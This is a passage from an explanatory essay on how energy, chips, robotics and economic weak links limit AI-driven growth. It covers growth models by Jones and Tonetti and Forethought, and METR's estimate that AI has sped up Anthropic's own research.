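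Explanations are harder to judge because a reader can find one convincing but be unable to apply it to a new problem. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to test how their tools affect researchers' understanding, as well as how much time the tools save. There was no established way to do so when they wrote in 2025.

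## How far do energy, materials and machines set the limit?

Once people have checked and understood a design, someone still has to build it. Electricity and chips limit how much thinking AI can do, and energy, materials and machines limit how much of the resulting work anyone can carry out. Shortages of power and chips are already slowing AI companies, although one large power station can supply a great deal of AI thinking. Adding factories and mines takes longer, but some researchers expect that to change once robots can build more robots.

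### Electricity and chips for AI

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). This was 17 per cent more than the year before, but only 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3 per cent of the world total. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025 and should triple by 2030.

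The world can generate that much electricity, but not always where and when AI companies want it. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Developers will not complete every project, so the eventual demand will be lower than the proposals suggest.

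Money has been easier to find than equipment. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects 75 per cent more in 2026. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) lists six bottlenecks on a timeline that runs to six years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, computer memory and advanced chip packaging. These are needed together, so a finished data centre is useless without a grid connection. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027, and until then somebody has to decide who gets the available computing power.

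Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. They have proposed or begun projects totalling 47 GW, but only about a fifth of these projects have reached land clearing or construction. A site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its computers use. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, so developers may have to wait for turbines instead. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply only 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States.

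Better software and chips can get more work out of the same electricity. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI answers replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. If each request used a thousand times as much, the same number of requests could take nearly 4,000 TWh a year, or 14 per cent of the world's electricity.

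A power shortage therefore slows the growth of AI but does not stop it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the number of AI systems the world could run, at a roughly constant level of ability, was growing 25-fold a year. Efficiency contributed a factor of 10 and additional computing power a factor of 2.5. If computing power grew only as fast as the IEA expects AI's electricity use to grow, about 25 per cent a year, the number would still rise about 12-fold a year. But efficiency cannot improve tenfold every year for ever, and the paper expected the largest training runs to reach power and other limits within a decade.

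### How many AI workers could one gigawatt run?

A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, from a series by the researcher Damon Binder, supplies the figures for an estimate:

- A server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts, so one gigawatt runs about 83,000 servers.
- Each server can do 30 petaflops, or 30 million billion calculations a second.
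- Matching a human brain takes one petaflop.
- A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes an average of 0.23 petaflops around the clock.

Multiplying 83,000 by 30 and dividing by 0.23 gives about 11 million workers. Each server costs about $425,000 including buildings and cooling, so the installation would cost $35 billion, or about $3,300 per worker.

The brain figure is the weakest part of this estimate. It comes from a 2020 study by Joe Carlsmith, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If the true figure is up to a hundred times higher or lower, one gigawatt could run anywhere from 110,000 to 1.1 billion workers. At 110,000 workers, each would need about $325,000 of equipment. If servers last five years and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, each worker would cost about $73,000 a year, which is not cheap. Chips also rarely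 run at full speed. At a third of full speed, the central estimate falls to under 4 million workers. All these figures assume that the software uses each calculation as well as a brain would.

On the central estimate, electricity would not prevent the "country of geniuses" that Amodei describes. A million copies thinking at ten times human speed would need as much computing as ten million brains, and running them would take about 4 GW. That is 35 TWh a year, about 7 per cent of what data centres used in 2025.

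Physics leaves room for far better chips. At room temperature, the Landauer limit for erasing one bit is

kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. Binder's server uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation, which is 140 million times as much. If a calculation with 8-bit numbers has to erase eight bits, the server uses about 17 million times the minimum, close to the LessWrong commenter's estimate of ten million.

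The brain is a nearer target for efficiency. It runs on about 20 watts, as the researcher Carl Shulman notes in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, while the server needs 400 watts for the same assumed petaflop. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, a twentyfold improvement is physically possible, because the brain is already that efficient.

### Robots that build robots

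AI can also help people get more from the machines they already have. The IEA estimates that proven uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3 per cent of what the world's final users consume. But better management of existing factories will not bring the whole world up to the living standard of a wealthy American, because that would take more than ten times today's physical output, according to Binder (2026) in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

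Binder argues that a shortage of workers stops factories from multiplying. Doubling their number today would achieve little because nobody could staff the new ones, which is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If robots could do the work, factories could make robots as well as machines, and the robots could build and run more factories. Growth would then depend on how quickly the whole set of mines, power stations, factories and robots could copy itself.

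Let g be the value of new machines, after replacing worn-out ones, that each dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. If all of them go back into production, the stock doubles in

ln 2 / g years

At g = 0.7, output doubles in about one year. To estimate g, Binder took the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest. With equipment running at the pace of a national emergency, part 1 of the series estimates g at 0.788, so output would double in about ten and a half months. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months.

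This is an estimate of physical output, and the effect on incomes would depend on what else stays scarce. It also applies to an economy that has already converted to making machines. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, because power stations need so much equipment, and two more years to double again.

Researchers at Forethought, the organisation behind *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, have reached similar conclusions. Binder cites Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's estimate for a fully automated economy as consistent with his own one-year figure. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, describes three stages in which AI would first direct human workers, then machines would copy themselves without people, and finally factories would place individual atoms. It also discusses the case for doubling every week.

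It may be physically possible for the energy system to double every ten days to a month, allowing for factories and delays. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder describes a solar power system whose parts need to last only one year, so they can be much lighter. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Doubling this fast would require abundant robots and a kind of solar cell that nobody has yet deployed at scale. Binder accepts that robots and chips might hold growth back more than energy, because their supply chains are longer.

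In a discussion of Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, one reader suggested imitating living things, since fruit flies can double their biomass in one to three days. But organisms grow from food provided by something else, and Binder points out that even fast-growing algae cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Biology therefore shows that matter can copy itself quickly, but it doesn't show that an industrial economy can do the same.

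### What robots can do in 2026

The argument depends on robots that can do most physical jobs, and no such robot exists yet. According to Binder, today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can operate robot arms and fly drones. Full-sized humanoids still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars because companies make few of them and do much of the engineering by hand. Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

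Price is not the main obstacle to using robots. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker day and night would save about $263,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks. At half the speed and half the hours, it would still pay for itself in under six months. A robot that dropped one part in ten, however, might never pay for itself.

Binder thinks better AI will supply the missing skill. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. This shows that machines can do skilled work when a competent operator controls them. But people mostly used remote control in places they could not go themselves, so these examples do not show that robots can work as quickly and cheaply as people in ordinary jobs. Yuval Elani's doubts about laboratory robots concerned this sort of varied, fiddly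 work.

Nobody knows how long the gap will last. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, said in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* that AI would more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. That would require it to run mines, power stations and chip factories as well as data centres.

### Mining, wear and permits

Faster growth would use up the best ores first. In part 1, Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so this lowers g by 0.02. A reader objected that extracting gold and silver from common rock at today's rate would cost more than the economy's entire output, and electronics need gold. People would use much less of both metals at such prices, but an average for all metals can still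 miss a shortage of one.

Oil would run short sooner, because making the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most oil reserves. An economy could run on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels, but at today's costs it would take nearly two years to double in size.

Wear makes less difference. For the main estimate, Binder assumes that a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however hard it works. If wear rose in proportion to use, g would fall by about 0.025. Slow construction matters more, because a half-built factory produces nothing. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Even with these delays, Binder finds that output would double in well under two years.

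Chips are a more serious worry. A reader of part 1 argued that factories for the most advanced chips are so complex that the industry might not be able to double its output every year, even with more money. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, but said he had not studied the question in detail. Their small share is little reassurance if robots cannot work without them. The memory shortage shows how one component can delay a much larger investment.

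Governments could also block construction by refusing permits, even where land, money and machines are available. Shulman expects some government to allow construction because the gains would be so large, much as the United Arab Emirates has attracted investment to Dubai. Other countries would then feel pressure to follow. But the first country to agree would still need to import chips and turbines, so the countries that make them could delay it. Residents who oppose a nearby power line may also want the electricity it carries, so local opposition is partly a coordination problem.

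Binder also considers tasks that robots never learn. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works only if those people can learn the remaining task and live where employers need them. A person who shared Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum fairly concluded that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

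### The heat left over

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however cleanly they generate it. NASA Earth Observatory's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget* gives the average sunlight Earth absorbs as about 240 watts per square metre. That is about 71 per cent of the roughly 340 watts per square metre that arrive at the top of the atmosphere.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules. That averages about 19 terawatts, or 0.037 watts for each square metre of Earth's surface. Adding heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight would take 2.4 watts per square metre, which is about 64 times as much, or six doublings of the 2025 supply.

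Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the resulting warming. If x is the extra heat as a share of absorbed sunlight and the average surface temperature is 288 degrees above absolute zero, then

warming = 288 × ((1 + x)^(1/4) − 1)

For x = 0.01, the formula gives a warming of about 0.7°C. The extra heat would be nearly as large as the 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gases now add. Three more doublings would bring the warming to about 6°C. One study the paper cites found that this might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. The formula leaves out further changes in the climate, such as in cloud cover, so the true warming could be greater.

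Solar power adds less heat because it uses sunlight that has already reached Earth. Panels still warm the planet if they absorb light that the ground would have reflected into space. Suppose the ground under a black panel would have reflected 30 per cent of the light, and the panel turns 25 per cent into electricity. Each unit of electricity then comes with 1.2 units of extra heat, compared with 2.5 from a fuel-burning power station that is 40 per cent efficient. The panel would add much less heat over dark ground.

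Materials would run short at about the same scale. The solar power system in part 4 would need 884 million tonnes of copper to supply 1,000 terawatts, and known reserves are 980 million tonnes. It would use up current tin reserves near that scale, and iodine and caesium reserves at around 100 terawatts. However, seawater contains more iodine, and other designs might not need caesium.

Waste heat would restrict heavy industry long before it restricted thinking. Shared equally among eight billion people, the 1 per cent budget comes to about 150 kilowatts each. If all of it went to AI minds that used 400 watts each, every person could have about 380 of them running day and night, or more than 7,000 if they were as efficient as the human brain. Companies could also put computers in orbit, as Shulman suggests, and send only the results back to Earth.

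### Years, decades and limits in principle

How soon these limits matter depends on how fast people and machines build. Energy supply grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025, and at that rate it would take about 250 years to grow 64-fold, which is six doublings. If robots took over production and total energy use followed Binder's path for electricity, the first doubling would take four years, the second two years, and each of the other four one to two years. All six would take 10 to 14 years.

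| Limit | When it binds | What could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory for AI chips | Now, until at least the end of 2027 | More chip factories, more efficient models |
| Turbines, transformers and grid connections | Now, in some cases for several years | New factories, faster permits, better use of existing grids |
| Robot skill | Now; forecasts of full automation run to a decade or more | Better AI control |
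| Cheap oil | After about two doublings of an automated economy | Electric machinery, solar and nuclear power |
| Waste heat | A decade or more after full automation, or centuries at today's growth | Solar power, computing in space |
| Minimum energy per erased bit | Only in principle, since chips use over ten million times as much | Computing methods that erase fewer bits |

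## How much faster would technology and the economy move?

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up progress differ greatly. In one prominent economic model, Americans in 2060 are only 13 per cent richer than they would have been at the old rate of growth. Researchers at Forethought expect a century of technological progress in a decade. The two forecasts measure slightly different things, since a discovery can come years before it makes anyone richer. But most of the gap comes from how quickly each side expects machines to take over the tasks that still need people.

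### Weak links

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) built the cautious model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* around weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output, no matter how well the other tasks go. (This is Charles Jones, not the Northwestern economist Jones who took up Amodei's question about marginal returns.) Aghion, Jones and Jones suggested in an earlier paper that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

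In the model, the economy combines the output of many tasks:

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that get done, and α₁ and α₂ are their weights, which add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …). Suppose a firm does only designing and building, with equal weights, and starts with one unit of each, so its output is 1. Ten times as much design raises that to 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even infinite design can't raise it above 2, because the firm is still building at the old rate.

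Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. Economists' many estimates of how easily machines replace workers in the economy as a whole are nearly always below 1. Those estimates should be higher than σ, because they include the gain from handing whole tasks to machines. Evidence from computers also suggests that σ is low. Computing has become vastly cheaper and firms use far more of it, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

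### What unlimited software would be worth

The same formula gives the value of doing some tasks infinitely well. In a competitive economy, a task's share of total costs equals its weight times (its output ÷ Y)^((σ−1)/σ). Let s be the combined share of the tasks that AI takes over, so the others account for 1 − s. The exponent is negative, so when the output of the AI tasks becomes infinite, their terms in the formula fall to zero. If the output of every other task stays the same, then

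new Y^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × old Y^((σ−1)/σ)

and therefore

new Y ÷ old Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise total output by about 2 per cent, and unlimited output of tasks that make up half of all costs would double total output.

In these figures, the people and machines that used to do the AI's tasks sit idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks instead, and do them as well as those already there, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers and machines, and the total gain becomes (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

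| σ | Software (2% of costs), nobody moves | Software, everyone moves | Half of all costs, nobody moves | Half of all costs, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 19% | 138% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 35% | 169% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 100% | 300% |

This difference matters for a widely repeated figure. Conversable Economist (2026) reports Jones's calculation that GDP would rise by only 19 per cent if AI replaced half of all economic inputs, including all cognitive labour. That matches the row for σ = 0.2 with nobody moving. If everyone moved, GDP would more than double. The actual gain should lie somewhere in between, because a laid-off accountant can't become an electrician overnight and an office block can't easily become a factory. The gain is finite in either case, and for software alone it is small.

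Jones and Tonetti's forecasts do let workers and capital move between tasks, so the forecasts don't depend on this simplification.

### Seventy years of automation

To see what automation has done so far, Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if US businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did. By their estimate, 87 per cent of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. (Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output that extra workers and capital do not explain.)

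A firm gains almost nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. In US private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if machines could still do only the tasks they did in 1950, further improvements would matter less and less, because the tasks left to people would soon limit output.

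The 87 per cent figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people in private business could be as small as 0.1 points a year. The figure also depends on σ. At σ = 0.1 the lost growth is 57 per cent, and at σ = 0.5 it is 134 per cent, which would mean that productivity had fallen.

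The estimates also changed between drafts. In February 2026 the two economists put automation's share of past growth at around half, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gave the machines' lead as at least 5 points a year, while the March version gave it as at least 3. The general finding, that growth came from using machines for more and more tasks, did not change.

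### Two futures for the economy

Jones and Tonetti then added a feedback loop in which machines help produce ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They ran two versions of this model forward in time.

If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Real income cannot be infinite, so the model must stop describing the economy before then, but it shows growth accelerating without a natural stopping point.

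The two versions differ mainly in how fast machines take over human tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines did 81 per cent of tasks in 2023. In the slow version, they initially take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and in the fast version about 4 per cent. At those rates, the number of human tasks would halve in 41 years in the slow version and 17 years in the fast one.

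A single number, Φ, decides whether growth eventually explodes. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 per cent is how fast people improve at their tasks, and 3 per cent is the economy's initial growth rate, including population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. The fast version has a Φ of about 2. The slow version comes to 0.95 when Jones and Tonetti calculate it exactly, which is so close to 1 that a slightly faster pace of automation would tip it over. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19 per cent a year, but the economy would approach that rate so slowly that people alive today would barely notice.

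In the slow version, whether machines ever learn the last few tasks hardly affects income for 75 years. When Jones and Tonetti left 3 per cent of tasks to people for ever, the path of income was indistinguishable from its path under full automation until the next century.

### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches its much faster forecast by asking how much research people and AI could do. As the opening section mentioned, its simple model needs a thousandfold increase in research effort. The reasoning behind a number of that size starts from an idea production function, a formula for how research turns into technology. Economists commonly use one that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

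growth of technology per year = δ × L^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, L is research effort and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they partly duplicate each other's work. β is above zero because ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. If that has been just enough to keep technology growing steadily, another century of progress at the same pace would require about 50 times today's effort by the end, because later ideas are much harder to find. Fitting that century into ten years also requires researchers to make progress ten times as fast. If they never duplicate work (λ = 1), they need ten times today's effort at the start of the decade and about 500 times at the end. If steady progress required effort to grow by 5 per cent a year instead of 4,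 the final figure would be about 1,300. If researchers duplicate some work (λ = 0.5), the 500 rises to 5,000.

Forethought's paper estimates that, at the 25-fold yearly growth from the previous section, AI could go from matching human research effort to 500 times that level in about two years. A more cautious estimate in the paper allows for limits on power, chips and new algorithms. Effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, would then grow about fivefold a year, or ten million-fold over a decade. If AI developers turned all of that growth into cheaper AI researchers, the 500-fold increase would take about four years from the point where AI matched human research effort. The ten-thousandfold increase that the paper uses to allow for slow experiments would take less than six.

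So the supply of thinking looks ample, but whether it counts as research effort depends on what else research needs. In the weak-link formula, if freed workers move to the remaining tasks, AI that does nine-tenths of research tasks infinitely well raises research output at most 27-fold at σ = 0.3. AI would have to do almost 99 per cent of the tasks to raise output 500-fold, or 91 per cent at σ = 0.61, a value that one recent model uses for AI research. The remaining tasks include running experiments, waiting for the results of clinical trials, and any checking that only people can do.

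### The average field and the slowest field

The Forethought paper predicts uneven progress, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology speeding up most, and drug development and high-energy physics speeding up less. Average progress could still amount to a century's worth in a decade, because the average does not depend only on the slowest field.

Suppose there are ten equally important fields, and seven of them move 14 times as fast while three do not change. Average progress is about ten times as fast. But if people can use the advances only in combination, the weak-link formula at σ = 0.5 gives a speed-up of less than three. A decade of discoveries at this pace would therefore amount to about a century of scientific progress, but could bring as little as three decades of useful change, depending on how much each field needs the others.

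Both ways of counting make sense for some purposes. New theorems and new weapons don't have to wait for faster clinical trials, which is why the Forethought paper argues from its forecast that governments should prepare early. But a house needs land, materials, a permit and somebody to wire it, and cheaper architectural design does little to provide these.

### Explosive growth with bottlenecks

Weak links do not rule out explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better chips help AI researchers, for example, and better AI helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

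In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and just 5 per cent of research tasks elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The researchers find that bottlenecks do not change this result as long as machines take over tasks fast enough.

In the weak-link formula, the same low σ can go with ordinary or explosive growth, depending on how fast tasks are automated. At σ = 0.3, each halving of the human share of tasks raises the most the economy can produce about 2.7-fold, if the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. When a halving takes 41 years, as at the start of Jones and Tonetti's slow version, that limit rises by about 2.4 per cent a year. When it takes 17 years, the limit rises by about 6 per cent a year. If a halving took two years, the limit would rise by 64 per cent a year.

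More research also doesn't necessarily mean more goods. In a review of the economics, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then reproduce themselves. Automating research would add to this growth but might not be enough on its own. The self-building factories discussed in the previous section are therefore at least as important to GDP as AI scientists.

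### What the critics dispute

Most criticism of Jones and Tonetti concerns what their history leaves out. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) calls their account of past growth very reasonable but finds nothing specific to AI in the model. In the model, ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own development more than it speeds up anything else. It also has no digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human population. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is far easier than building a model with them.

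Companies may not always aim at the worst bottleneck. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between bold inventions and small improvements. In the model, AI makes bold inventions easier but also helps rivals replace them sooner. Under certain conditions, firms become more ambitious as AI does more of the research, but beyond some point they return to small improvements. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason to doubt that market incentives would automatically clear every bottleneck.

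The blog Bayesian Investor traces nearly all of the disagreement to robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for decades, such as calming a dementia patient through a confused night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Jones has since raised the forecast in his own fast scenario to 13 per cent for that year. If general-purpose robots arrive around 2030, σ will matter much less, because the weak links will be energy or minerals rather than human labour. Today's robots still lack the skill for these jobs, so the criticism rests on a forecast, but robots' progress is the right thing to watch.

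How soon machines take over physical work may depend on how fast computing grows. In an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as automating an hour of cognitive work. If computing grows by about 22 per cent a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. But the computing power available to run AI has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 92 years would fall to 20, though shortages of power and equipment make such growth hard to sustain for that long. Bara's figures are illustrative, and better robot hands could matter more than extra computing.

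### Faster research at Anthropic

A feedback loop should appear first in AI research itself, because its products are digital and researchers can test many of them quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models are now improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

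This was more than some well-informed people expected. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected much acceleration.

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, Amdahl's law, which also limits the gain from faster drug design, could explain why the company as a whole only doubled its pace. If half the work became 12 times as fast and the other half stayed the same, the whole would be about 1.85 times as fast.

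METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times. Its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in everyday usefulness. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal by saying the details could help others go faster, but accepts that it makes METR's work harder to check. He adds that, according to METR, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

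A doubling in the rate of AI progress is well short of the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. It also concerns only one company, in a field that suits AI unusually well. Still, it is good evidence that AI can speed up research while people remain essential to it.

### Would the speed-up keep growing?

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come faster, so a single doubling is not enough. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) works out when AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI must learn to do more of the research tasks, or the tasks left to humans become a bottleneck. It must also do more with each chip, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

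Tadepalli measures both as returns on research. A value above 1 means that doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the quantity being measured. He estimates 3.45 for the limit that human tasks impose and 1.07 for the work AI can do per chip. Both must exceed 1 for progress to become explosive, and the second only just does. When he varied the estimates within their plausible ranges, progress became explosive in 49 per cent of simulations. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and for training new models, so a shortage of chips could still stop an explosion that the model allows. But the supply of chips could also grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a loop in which higher output pays for more computing and data.

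Extra researchers may also help less than these models imply. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models wrongly treat every doubling of research effort as equally useful, however many researchers there already are. In practice, people have to divide research into pieces, work on them at the same time and combine the results, and some steps have to wait for others, as in drug development.

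The time each round of AI improvement takes also limits progress. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the time for one round shrinks towards zero. Suppose each new AI system is twice as good at research as the last. If a round always takes a month, research ability grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which is still finite. If the first round takes a month and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two months. But developers have to train and test each model, so the rounds must eventually stop getting shorter. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which suggests that rounds now take a month or two, though a new model may not always amount to a full round of improvement.

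Ord's argument counts against the most extreme forecasts, such as infinite growth in six years, but not against a century of progress in a decade, which needs a large speed-up for a limited time.

### Looking for it in the statistics

Productivity statistics will eventually show which forecast was closer. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's model are too old to do so, since they end in 2023 for private business as a whole and in 2017 for most individual industries. But the model's two versions soon diverge. Growth of more than 6 per cent in income per person by 2030 would be easy to distinguish from the usual 2 per cent, but a rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent would take decades to notice amid ordinary booms and recessions.

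Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, so a few more years of slow growth would not prove that AI has little effect. US income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise this rate. In his slides, he also considers the possibility that great inventions kept growth from slowing, and that AI may merely be the next one.

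GDP would also leave out some of what people want most from cheap intelligence. It counts what people pay for, so a cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease could reduce GDP at first, because families would spend less on care. Conversable Economist suggests that health gains may matter more to people than AI's effect on economic growth.

AI could cause harm before the weak links improve. A system needs all its essential parts to work, so breaking one can be enough to stop it. Jones gives the example of a criminal using an AI that is brilliant at software to break into the financial system or a virus laboratory. An economy could face that danger even if its income were growing by only 2 per cent a year.

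## Why do problems persist when a solution is known?

Many problems persist even though people know how to solve them and could afford to. Better designs and faster robots don't help much when a solution needs the agreement of people who have reasons to refuse. In *The moon and the ghetto* (1977), the American economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the moon could not fix its slums.

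Shortly before the first moon landing mission launched in 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy and up to 150 marchers told Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, that the money would be better spent on feeding people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*, Paine replied that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play", and that he would not launch if staying on the ground could solve it.

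To reach the moon, NASA could order parts, test them and see whether the rocket flew, and it didn't need the agreement of anyone living at the landing site. Rebuilding a poor district affects tenants, landlords, schools, employers and taxpayers, who want different things and may not agree on what would count as success. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) also compares medicine with education, two areas within social policy. Medicine had learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple people, while methods of educating children had hardly improved in the same countries, with the same universities.

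### When a technical fix works

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, proposed three rules for predicting when technology will solve a social problem. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains them with the example of vaccines:

- The technology must contain most of what links the problem to its solution. A vaccine does nearly all the work of preventing a disease, so it succeeds even in a badly run health system.
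- People must be able to judge the results by standards that few dispute. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their effect is hard to argue with, so doctors, parents, schools and insurers can all act on it.
- Research must be improving a standard technique that already exists. Vaccination began more than two centuries ago with folk wisdom and trial and error, and researchers have been refining it ever since.

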